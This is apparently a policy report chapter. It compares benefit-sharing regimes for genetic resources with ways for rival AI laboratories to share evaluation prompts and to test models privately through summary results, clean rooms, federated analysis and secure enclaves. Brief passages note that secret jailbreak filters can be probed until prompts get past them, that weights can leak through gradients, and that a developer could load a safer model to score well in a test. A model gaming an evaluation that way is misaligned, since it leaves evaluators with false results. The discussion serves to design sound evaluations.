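Governments have tried three ways of sharing the benefits from the genetic material of plants, animals and microbes. In the first, each user negotiates a contract with the country that has the material. In the second, countries put listed crops into a common pool, and everyone uses it on the same terms. In the third, anyone may download genetic sequences for free, and governments ask the companies that profit from them to pay into a fund. The third is the closest to AI research, because people can copy an evaluation dataset, as they can a genetic sequence, without help from its source.

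### A contract for each country

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a UN treaty agreed in 1992, recognises each country's right to decide who may use its genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the convention, has set a procedure for exercising that right since 2014. It has 142 members, including China but not the United States. Unless a country chooses otherwise, users must get its permission before they start (prior informed consent). They must also agree a contract that sets out what they will give back (mutually agreed terms). Under CBD guidance, this can be money, such as royalties, or something else, such as research results.

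Suppose a botanist in Munich wants to study the chemistry of a medicinal plant from Cameroon:

1. She asks Cameroon's authority for consent, which lasts a year.
2. She uses that year to agree terms with the people who will provide the plant. The contract must say how she will use the plant sustainably and how she will share any benefits.
3. With both documents, she can request a permit.
4. Cameroon may publish the permit as an internationally recognised certificate, so that others can see she got the plant lawfully.
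5. German officials may check her papers.

If she then wants a related plant from Ethiopia, she has to start again under Ethiopian law.

The procedure can fail even when officials try to enforce it. According to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026), Germany has fined users in two cases and let others get the missing documents afterwards. German officials had to drop some proceedings because the country of origin did not answer when asked whether its rules applied.

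### What the contracts returned

Countries reported issuing about 24,250 permits. Most were for non-commercial research, and some were ordinary export permits that had little to do with benefit-sharing. By March 2026, 34 countries had published 6,269 international certificates, up from 146 in 2018. India issued more than half of all certificates, according to an official report cited by Indian Masterminds.

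Countries seem to be issuing certificates more slowly. The Indian magazine Down To Earth counted 4,344 certificates in November 2022, and countries had issued more than 1,000 a year over the previous three years. Since then they have added about 580 a year. Late paperwork may explain part of the fall, because 41 countries had permits they had not yet published.

Only 23 countries reported how much money they received, and the total was about $53 million. India received $34.6 million of it, Costa Rica $5.3 million and South Africa $4.6 million. Van Vooren and Gevrenova (2026), lawyers who advise companies on these rules, reached a similar total, which they calculated as about $6.2 million a year. They say that a large company typically spends between several hundred thousand and several million dollars a year complying with access laws, and that a few spend more than $10 million. One company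 can therefore spend more on compliance in a year than all the countries together receive.

The compliance figures don't come from a neutral source. They are drawn from the lawyers' own practice, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of the new fund for sequence data. But the governments' reports support the main point. Brazil, which has more plant species than any other country, reported about $2 million over roughly 25 years. The managers of Brazil's benefit-sharing fund spent at least $315,000 on running costs between 2020 and May 2025.

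Benefits other than money were more common. Of the 74 countries that require consent, 59 said they had received them, most often as research results, followed by scientific collaboration and joint papers, then training. Ethiopia reported only $71,022 in cash, but a project there to sell products from East African sandalwood created more than 130 permanent jobs and gave one village a pumped water supply. These benefits are hard to add up because a country can report receiving them after a single training course. CBD (2025) has asked countries for the information needed to count joint papers with authors from the country that supplied the material.

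Benefit-sharing payments are more reliable when somebody can collect them at one point in an industry. In 2019 South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed to pay the Khoi and San peoples, whose knowledge of the plant it uses, 1.5 per cent of the price farmers get for the crop. The tea processors pay the levy, so nobody has to work out whose knowledge each product used. The San had first claimed a share about nine years earlier. The parties to the agreement are also in the same country and answer to the same courts.

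### Scientists who met delay

Scientists complain that rules written for drug companies also restrict taxonomists who only want to name species. In "When the cure kills", published in *Science* in 2018, the Indian entomologist K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues argued that national access laws were stifling non-commercial research. More than 170 other scientists signed the article. Prathapan works in a country that supplies genetic resources, so the objection did not come only from rich countries that wanted free samples.

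The article is testimony, and good measurements of the delay are scarce. The CBD Secretariat's indicators on access count the countries that issue permits, not the weeks that applicants wait. They also leave out botanists who read the forms and decide to study a German plant instead.

Provider countries can reply that some of them exempt non-commercial research, and that 21 of those that reported don't require consent at all. France exempts species that laboratories commonly use. Many authorities say they lack staff who understand both genetics and contracts, and simpler forms would only partly solve that problem. And if a country exempts all academic work, a university may later license a discovery to a company.

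Brazil tried to deal with that last problem by changing when scientists must contact the government. Under its 2001 rules, they needed authorisation before they began studying the genes of native species. A 2015 law let most of them start without it, provided they register online before publishing, applying for a patent or sending samples abroad, so the government still learns who is using which species.

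The laboratories in Boston and Beijing would face the same problem as the botanist if their lawyers negotiated terms for each batch of prompts. A contract covering a year's exchange would spread the legal cost, as would a rule that lets each laboratory start work at once and settle the terms of any commercial use later.

### A common pool of seeds

Plant breeders could hardly work under contracts like the botanist's. A modern wheat variety may have dozens of ancestors from many countries, and a breeder who needed a separate agreement for each would spend more time negotiating than breeding. In 2001, governments therefore adopted a different arrangement for food crops, the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the seed treaty. It now has 155 members.

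The treaty's pool covers 29 forage plants and 35 groups of crops, including wheat, rice and maize. Countries contribute any seeds of these plants that their governments manage and that are in the public domain. The list is a political compromise and leaves out soya beans, tomatoes and groundnuts.

A breeder who wants seed from the pool accepts a standard contract and doesn't negotiate. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) sets out the two ways to pay:

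| | Pay for a product | Pay for a whole crop |
|---|---|---|
| When the breeder pays | When it sells a new product that contains material from the pool and restricts others from using it for research and breeding | On all its sales of that crop, whether or not they contain material from the pool |
| Rate | 0.77 per cent of sales | 0.5 per cent of sales |
| Cost to a company with $100 million of wheat sales, $10 million of them from one restricted variety | $77,000 a year | $500,000 a year |

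The second option is cheaper only if restricted products make up more than about 65 per cent of the company's sales of that crop, so the first is the obvious choice for most breeders.

Under the first option, a breeder who leaves the new variety open to other breeders owes nothing, though it may pay voluntarily. The usual legal protection for plant varieties doesn't trigger a payment because it lets competitors breed from them, but a patent often does. The rule has a good purpose, because a company that shares its improvements is already giving something back, but it also exempts many successful products from payment.

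By the early 2020s, more than 5 million samples had moved under the standard contract. Most came from the research centres of CGIAR, an international network that breeds crops for developing countries. Many samples go to the same recipients year after year, and the total includes transfers within a country. At their 2025 session, members agreed that future reports should separate domestic transfers from international ones.

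The money came much more slowly. The first sizeable payment from a company came in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems paid about $119,000. Breeding a variety can take ten years, which explains some of the wait. But in 2025 the European members pointed out that compulsory payments by users still made up only 2 per cent of contributions to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund. Governments gave most of the rest. Norway, for example, pledged a yearly sum equal to 0.1 per cent of the value of seed sold there.

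The fund's latest round supports 28 projects at a cost of $11 million. If compulsory payments had supplied 2 per cent of that, they would have paid for little more than half of one project. The fund received no voluntary contributions from companies in 2024 and 2025. The United States proposed deleting a sentence stating this from a draft resolution, and the other delegates agreed.

### Twelve years of reform

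In 2013 the treaty's members set up a working group to get more money from users. It met 14 times. Rich countries wanted to add more crops to the pool, which they said would attract more users and so more payments. Developing countries wanted to see payments before they offered more seeds.

At meetings in 2018 and 2019, the group reached a tentative compromise to cover all crops held by governments in the public domain, with exceptions for some native species. But the talks collapsed in November 2019, largely over sequence data. As with flu viruses, a company that has a sequence may not need to sign a contract for the physical material. Developing countries wanted compulsory payments for using such data, while some rich countries said sequences fell outside the treaty. The talks restarted in 2022.

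Members met in Lima in November 2025 to finish the reform. They still disagreed about sequence data, which crops to add, and how companies should pay. Most favored a subscription, which would bring in money every year, but some rich countries wanted to let companies keep paying for single products. Some of the proposed rates differed by a factor of ten.

On the last evening the chair, Alwin Kopše of Switzerland, proposed a compromise in which members would adopt a new contract immediately and fill in the payment rates at their next session. Switzerland, the United States, Canada and several European countries supported this. India, speaking for Asian developing countries, Latin America and the Near East, objected that delegates had received a complex legal text late, in English only, after days of closed meetings. African countries also refused to adopt it. The session ended without agreement,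 and the old contract remains in force.

Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel's *Seed Treaty* (2025) says the compromise clearly favored developed countries. The campaign group they write for, Third World Network, objected that the compromise would have expanded access to seeds while postponing the duty to pay. Down To Earth's *The Lima standoff and the rise of “biodiversity cartels”* contrasts the "paper benefits" provider countries have received with their real sacrifice. The trade magazine Seed World, in *Is Multilateralism Dead?*, regrets the loss of an agreement it thinks the world urgently needed.

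Both complaints have some merit. Rich countries are probably right that a pool without tomatoes or soya beans is less useful to companies. But after two decades of small payments, they were asking developing countries to adopt a contract before its payment rates had been settled. A firm rate, even a low one, might have been easier to accept.

The pool has still given countries easy access to seeds, which counts as a benefit under the treaty. A country that puts in its own beans can take out wheat, rice and potatoes from other countries. This is valuable because few countries could feed themselves well on crops that originated within their borders. Countries that mainly wanted money have more reason to feel cheated.

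The same rule could apply to shared test prompts. Boston would owe a payment if it used Beijing's prompts to build a product and kept the product closed, but it would owe nothing if it published an improved dataset. But Beijing would have to rely on Boston to report what it had built. In Lima, Morocco proposed that the treaty's staff collect details from seed suppliers and share them only with the members, in confidence where necessary. Canada opposed the proposal, and delegates dropped it.

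### A fund for data that anyone can copy

Scientists can now read a plant's DNA, post the sequence online and throw the leaf away. Negotiators call such data "digital sequence information", and much of it is in open databases such as GenBank. A company may compare thousands of sequences from a hundred countries to design one enzyme, and a contract with a single country would not cover that work.

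In 2022 the CBD's members agreed to create a shared system for sequence data, and in 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, they decided how it would work. The data stays free to download. Companies above a certain size in industries that depend on it, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay into the Cali Fund. Universities and public databases aren't expected to pay. At least half the money should go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

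The suggested contribution is 1 per cent of a company's profit or 0.1 per cent of its revenue. The two are equal when profit is 10 per cent of revenue, so companies with higher margins would prefer to pay on revenue. For example, a drug company with $20 billion in revenue and $4 billion in profit would owe $40 million based on profit or $20 million based on revenue.

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. Its designers had mentioned a possible income of $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025 it had received one contribution of $1,000 and earned $7 in interest, according to its *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the fund had received $7,085 from three companies. The British company Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and the British company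 TierraViva AI gave the original $1,000. Two other companies had promised another $3,571.

### Why companies don't pay

The payments are voluntary, and a company gets the data whether or not it pays. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, told The Straits Times that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. The CBD's decision invites governments to pass laws or offer incentives, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country has such a law or is discussing one.

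In the monthly exchange between Boston and Beijing, each laboratory had a reason to keep sharing because the other could stop. Provider countries can't make that threat with genetic sequences. They can't take back a sequence that others have downloaded, and closing the public databases would hurt their own scientists too.

Companies also worry about paying twice. Brazil, Costa Rica, India and South Africa have access laws that cover sequence data as well as physical samples. A contributor to the Cali Fund is supposed to get a certificate, but a country might not accept it in place of a payment under its own law. A draft study for the CBD, which Van Vooren and Gevrenova describe, estimated that the system could raise from $5 million to $1 billion a year. Reaching the higher figure would require clear rules on who pays and for what, and on whether a contribution settles a company's obligations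 under national laws.

Guilherme Cintra, of the drug industry's international federation, said the system overlaps with existing law and relies on inaccurate assumptions about how companies use data to discover medicines. These are fair questions about the design, but they don't explain why a large company that accepts the principle couldn't make a modest payment while governments answer them. Landry thinks it's too early to call the fund a failure, because governments may still create conditions that lead companies to contribute.

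### What the 2026 conference decided

The CBD's members met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. In a letter to ministers, *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the COP17 Presidency asked whether the fund should start operating fully now or wait for more refined rules. It also asked whether companies should pay on all their revenue or only on products that use sequence data.

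The second question matters a lot, because if only a tenth of the drug company's revenue came from such products, its contribution would fall from $20 million to $2 million. A product-based charge is fairer to a company that seldom uses sequences, but a charge on total revenue avoids having to decide which products count. Under a product-based charge, a company that used a sequence early in a long research project could easily say that the final drug didn't depend on it.

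The conference president then proposed a compromise in CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*:

- The suggested rates stay at 1 per cent of profit or 0.1 per cent of revenue.
- A new working group develops the system further, and the secretariat commissions a study of other ways to pay, including a charge on particular products.
- The fund's steering committee can issue yearly certificates for the time being, but only to users who contribute money.
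- The fund can make early payments to countries and communities once it has $150 million.
- Members review the results at their next conference, in Quito in 2028.

Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts on 31 October. The president's text kept payment voluntary and left national access laws unaffected, so a certificate would not by itself protect a company from having to pay again under those laws. The $150 million threshold is about 21,000 times what the fund had received by October. Eight companies the size of the one in the example could together reach it in a year if they paid a share of their revenue, but the text doesn't require them to.

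The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, warned in the *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026) that the system must not become another way to extract genetic resources from poorer countries and sell them without consent or a fair return. The Alliance wants provider countries and indigenous peoples to have a say in how others produce and use the data. Requiring consent for every download would give them that control but bring back the delays that scientists complain about.

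### Moving material and delivering a return

| Design | Did material keep moving? | Did the return arrive? | Reciprocal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya contracts | Yes, but slowly for some users | Research results, joint work and training for many countries; substantial money for very few | Not as a system; some individual contracts may be |
| Seed treaty | Yes, in large numbers | Seeds, yes; money from users, hardly any | Yes for countries that draw on the pool; no for those that were waiting for money |
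| Cali Fund | Yes, because access doesn't depend on payment | Almost nothing so far | No |

The rating for the seed treaty is generous. The pool stayed open after the failures of 2019 and 2025, so seed exchange has survived serious disputes. But developing countries have refused to add crops, which shows that unkept promises can still limit an exchange.

The seed treaty and the Cali Fund kept material moving because users don't have to negotiate before they get it. Neither has a reliable way to make users pay afterwards. To enforce payment, governments could require a contribution before a company may sell its product, much as James Love proposes for pandemic medicines. Rival laboratories have no such authority over each other, so they would do better to ask for returns that each can confirm it has received, such as data, joint work and training.

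A laboratory could also keep some bargaining power by publishing only part of a dataset. If Beijing wrote 10,000 test prompts, it could publish 8,000 and offer the other 2,000 only to partners who supply prompts of their own. Other researchers could still use most of the dataset, and the unpublished prompts would be less likely to end up in a model's training data. Beijing would need to write new prompts regularly, because Boston could keep the ones it had already received after it stopped contributing.

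## Whether analysis can travel instead of data

A laboratory can't take back prompts it has already sent abroad. With remote analysis, researchers send only questions and answers across the border and leave the data in place, so many of the rules on exporting data may not apply. They can do this by exchanging only summary results, by logging in to a guarded computer system, by running the same code at every site, or by using hardware that runs a test on a model without showing the test to the model's owner or the model to the test's owner.

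### Exchanging only summary results

The simplest method needs no special technology. Suppose both laboratories download Kimi K3 and want to know how often it gives harmful answers to real users' prompts:

1. They agree on the version of the model, its settings, the subjects to test and what counts as a failure.
2. Each laboratory runs its own prompts and grades the answers at home.
3. Each sends the other its number of prompts and failures for each subject.
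4. They add up the numbers.

| Failures | Beijing | Boston | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 120 of 1,000 (12%) | 90 of 750 (12%) | 210 of 1,750 (12%) |
| Hacking | 120 of 3,000 (4%) | 10 of 250 (4%) | 130 of 3,250 (4%) |
| All prompts | 240 of 4,000 (6%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 340 of 5,000 (6.8%) |

The combined figures are exactly what the laboratories would have found by putting all 5,000 prompts in one file. If they had exchanged only the overall rates in the bottom row, they might have concluded that the model is less safe in English. Boston's overall rate is higher only because three quarters of its prompts were about health, compared with a quarter of Beijing's. Neither laboratory could check this by reading the other's prompts, so they have to agree in advance how to break down the results. They also need to grade answers the same way, which they could test by both grading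 answers to the same hundred public prompts.

### Pooled results on COVID-19

The COVID-19 Host Genetics Initiative, which began in 2020, used this method to look for genetic variants that affect how ill people become. Each participating study compared patients' DNA with other people's and estimated the effect of each variant. Studies could send the initiative either individual records or summary results, according to *The causal relationship between circulating cytokines and critically ill COVID-19*. The initiative then combined the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

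combined effect = Σ(*b*/*s*²) / Σ(1/*s*²)

Here *b* is one study's estimate and *s* is its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. The initiative also tested whether the studies' estimates differed more than expected by chance, as *Polymorphism in interferon alpha/beta receptor contributes to glucocorticoid response* describes.

If the two laboratories combined their overall failure rates with this formula, they would get 6.5 per cent instead of 6.8, because the formula treats a low rate as more precise than a high one. The laboratories should therefore exchange counts where they can. For large genetic studies, the precision lost by combining summary results is usually negligible. In 2010 the statisticians Danyu Lin and Donglin Zeng showed that this method is normally about as precise as analysing everyone's records together.

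The initiative grew quickly. Its October 2020 release covered 7,885 hospitalised patients from 21 studies, according to *Integrating single-cell sequencing data with GWAS summary statistics*. *Common genetic mechanisms between obesity and COVID-19 severity* describes a later release that included 32,519 hospitalised patients of European ancestry alone and compared them with about 2 million other people. *A second update on mapping the human genetic architecture of COVID-19* (Kanai, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) reports that the initiative had combined 82 studies from 35 countries and linked 51 regions of the genome to the disease, which no single country could have done so soon.

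The pooled data were not representative. In the October 2020 release, 93 per cent of participants had European ancestry. *A first update on mapping the human genetic architecture of COVID-19* reports that the initiative did not release full summary results for people of other ancestries because those groups were too small. Anyone who wanted individual records had to ask each contributing study. The initiative delivered what it promised, but no serious dispute seems to have tested it, so it does not yet count as reciprocal.

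Summary results can also reveal who took part in a study. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's DNA could use a study's published averages to tell whether that person had taken part. The NIH removed such averages from open access that year and restored most of them in 2018. The method needed averages for thousands of genetic variants, so a table of eight counts reveals far less. But the risk grows with every breakdown the laboratories exchange.

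### Working inside a guarded system

Some questions can't be settled with totals that the partners planned in advance. A researcher may need to explore the data, which a guarded research environment allows:

1. The host approves the researcher and the project.
2. The researcher logs in and analyses the data there, but can't download it.
3. When the researcher wants to take out a table or chart, the host's staff check that it doesn't identify anyone.
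4. The researcher receives only what the staff have cleared.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls an isolated environment of this kind a clean room. In a stricter version, the researcher never sees the real data. Researchers used OpenSAFELY, a British system, to find out who was most likely to die of COVID-19. They wrote their code using dummy records, and the system then ran it on the health records of about 17 million adults.

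Researchers can study a model's internals in a similar way. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American service led by Northeastern University, keeps large open-weight models running on shared computers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an example experiment that changes three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model as it completes the phrase "The truth is the". The change makes the model give the opposite answer, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher writes a few lines of code, the software turns them into a list of operations, and NDIF carries these out while the model runs. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher has marked for saving.

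The largest model Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe is the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In their tests on other models, sending an experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, and remote access was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Researchers need this kind of access. The team surveyed papers on model internals since February 2023 and found that 61 per cent studied small models far behind the best open ones.

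Access is free for researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, so the Beijing team might qualify through its Boston collaborators. The service can also load training checkpoints on request (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). The NSF gave $9 million to set it up, a modest sum for a facility that many universities can share. At two bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 70 H100s, a chip widely used for AI.

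NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as Claude, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could run the same kind of service without releasing their weights. Such a service could let the Beijing team study the internals of a closed American model for the first time.

### Sending the same code to every site

In federated analysis, a coordinator sends the same program to several sites. Each site runs it on its own data and sends back totals, which the coordinator combines. The method is more flexible than exchanging a single table because the coordinator can send a new question based on the result. Sites are also less likely to measure different things by accident, since they all run the same program. MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks, has a platform called MedPerf that tests medical AI systems this way while patient data stays at the hospitals.

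The sites can also train a model together. Suppose researchers in Boston and Beijing wanted a filter that recognises jailbreaks. Each site would briefly train a copy of the filter on its own list and send the changes in its weights to the coordinator. The coordinator would average the changes and send out the updated filter for another round, perhaps hundreds of times.

Those changes can reveal the data. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed training images and text from the updates a site would share. A filter trained on secret jailbreaks could also help an attacker, who could keep trying prompts until one got past it.

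If at least three sites take part, they can hide their individual totals. Suppose Beijing has 240 failures, Boston 100 and Amsterdam 60. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one site adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. The coordinator receives three numbers that look random but still add up to 400. This doesn't work for two sites, because Boston can subtract its own 100 from the combined 340 and learn that Beijing had 240.

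The Atlantic Council advises foreign companies in China's health sector to invest in federated learning and guarded research environments. This is sensible for patient records, where researchers usually need to keep only the data secret, but AI testers often need to keep their questions secret too.

### A private test on a private model

A developer can read any prompt that an evaluator sends to its closed model, and might train the next version on it, even by accident. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the weights, but few would. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way to protect both:

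1. The developer or the evaluator rents a computer with a secure enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts, so that the computer's operator should not be able to read it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and both parties check that it is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in its encrypted prompts.
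4. Each party approves the code that the other wants to run. A party can hide parts of its code if the system confirms that those parts use only functions that can't send anything out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

Methods that keep data encrypted throughout the computation can do the same without trusted hardware, but they are usually far too slow for a large language model.

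The first pilot, in 2024, involved the British AI institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that the participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing in the pilot was secret. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, all but 71 seconds of it spent writing, reviewing and approving the test. Lawyers and security staff would take much longer to review a test that involved real secrets.

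In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used MLCommons prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute then used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

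The AVERI test used a single H100 chip. The enclave should slow computing by less than 5 per cent, though that figure comes from the chip's maker, NVIDIA, not from the pilot. The report on the pilots gives neither scores nor the number of prompts, so the pilots show that the method works but not how safe the model is. Development was expensive. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $10,943,400 over two years for OpenMined's work on such tests, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation*.

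Others are developing the same technology. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Microsoft offers a service that runs language models in secure hardware and that Anthropic has published a design for one. But a model the size of Kimi K3 would need dozens of linked chips, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a model is built.

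### Who has to trust the hardware

An enclave protects both parties only if the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip don't collude against them. In the 2026 pilots, Google owned the model, ran the computers, and provided the service that checked the chip's signature. Trask and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that evaluators must trust Google more because it provided that service. They also say the evaluators could not inspect all of the model's software because removing the proprietary code would have been too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

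The report's claim that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory is too strong. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that reads traffic between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. It worked against the Intel and AMD enclaves that these systems rely on, and the researchers used keys stolen in the attack to undermine NVIDIA's protection too. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which the host always has.

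AVERI could reasonably decide that Google had too much to lose by cheating. It is harder to ask a Beijing laboratory to trust Google, Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, because all four are subject to American law. Chinese companies such as Hygon make processors with similar features, but a Boston laboratory would have the same worry about China. The laboratories could put the computer in a third country and have engineers from both sides watch it. This would make physical tampering harder, but they would still have to trust the chip's maker.

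By itself, the signed fingerprint also can't prove that the developer loaded the model it sells to the public. A developer that wanted a good score could load a safer one. The evaluator could reduce this risk by asking the public version similar questions and comparing the answers.

### Whether remote access is an export

Chinese, American and European authorities all treat remote access to personal data as a transfer, so the export rules still apply in a guarded environment, even though it makes copying harder. Such an environment helps legally only if the researchers send code and never see the chats.

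| Method | What crosses the border | Can the host read the visitor's question? | Effect on data export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary results | Totals | Yes, because the partners agree on it | The rules mostly don't apply |
| Guarded system, with a login | Everything the visitor can read | Yes | The rules apply in full |
| Guarded system, with code only | Code and cleared results | Yes | The rules mostly don't apply |
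| Same code at every site | Code, and totals or updates | Yes | The rules mostly don't apply to totals; updates are less certain |
| Secure hardware | Encrypted prompts or weights, and results | Not if the hardware works | The rules still apply to whatever leaves the country |

Totals contain no personal information, so China's exemption for academic cooperation should cover them unless they count as important data. The US bulk data rule is less of an obstacle because it doesn't restrict unpaid exchange. Technology controls may still apply in either country, and it is unclear whether China's would cover a service like NDIF.

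*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says its method lets outsiders test advanced models without compromising data sovereignty. That is true if sovereignty means that nobody else can read the data, but not if it means that the data stays in the country. When a Chinese laboratory tests a closed American model in an enclave, either the prompts leave China or the weights enter it. Encrypting users' chats doesn't anonymise them. American export rules exempt some encrypted files, but not if the sender stores them in China, and the enclave has to decrypt the weights to use them. If the enclave were in Singapore, the Chinese laboratory would be exporting prompts and the American company would be exporting weights.

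The laboratories can avoid most of this by using made-up prompts. The Beijing laboratory could write 2,000 of its own and send them, encrypted, to an enclave in the United States. The prompts would contain no personal information, and Google or another developer still couldn't train on them. It is less clear whether the laboratory could send its undisclosed jailbreaks this way. China's rules forbid giving foreigners details of undisclosed vulnerabilities. A lawyer could argue that sending the jailbreaks encrypted doesn't give anyone the details, because nobody can read them, but no authority is known to have accepted that argument.

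### What a result can give away

Even if the host never shares a record, its answers to outside researchers can reveal private information. Suppose the Boston team asks how many of 12,000 users' prompts about depression made the model fail, and the Beijing team answers 37. The Boston team then asks the same question but leaves out users from one small town, and the answer is 36. If only one user lives there, the Boston team has learned something about that person's mental health. The Beijing team could refuse to answer questions about fewer than, say, 20 people, but that wouldn't block either of these questions, which both cover thousands of users. It would also have to compare each question with earlier ones. It could instead add a small random number to each answer, which protects individuals but makes the answers less accurate and could hide a rare failure.

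Models leak in a similar way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who can see a model's activity and gradients (numbers that show how changing each weight would change the output) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, in some cases including the weights. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They could also limit how much data each experiment returns, although this would rule out some research.

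AVERI's staff received the model's full answers to grade them. Those answers might contain instructions for an attack, and a rival with enough answers, even ordinary ones, could train its own model to imitate the original, which is what American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing. An enclave could grade the answers automatically and release only a score, but an AI judge is sometimes wrong, and nobody could then check the grades.

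### What the partners still have to hand over

A developer can learn from a score of 94 per cent that its safeguards fail, but not how to repair them. OpenAI could fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day because the American testers told it what they were. In a fully private test, the developer never learns which prompts succeeded, so the evaluator must either leave the weakness in place or reveal at least some of its test. It could give the successful prompts to what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls a clean team, employees who may see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. The evaluator would then have to replace those prompts, because it could no longer be sure they were secret.

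These methods also work best when researchers know what to look for. A program can count how often 500 known jailbreaks succeed. Discovering a new one is harder, because a tester has to read each answer, notice something odd, and try another approach. The tester can do this through a chat window, but then the host sees every attempt. An enclave could keep the conversation private if it returned each answer to the tester. Agents are harder to test in an enclave, because they may need to browse websites and run software, and an enclave protects what is inside it by blocking most outside contact.

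Comparing the internals of two closed models would be the hardest task. Teams in Boston and Beijing could each run the same experiment locally and exchange a few totals, such as how often each model's internal activity shows that it has recognised a harmful request. That would show whether the models fail at the same stage. To find out whether they fail for the same reason, researchers would probably need to bring together detailed recordings of both models' internal activity, which are the recordings most likely to expose the weights. They could make this comparison on open-weight models today, but they would be assuming that the closed ones fail in the same way.
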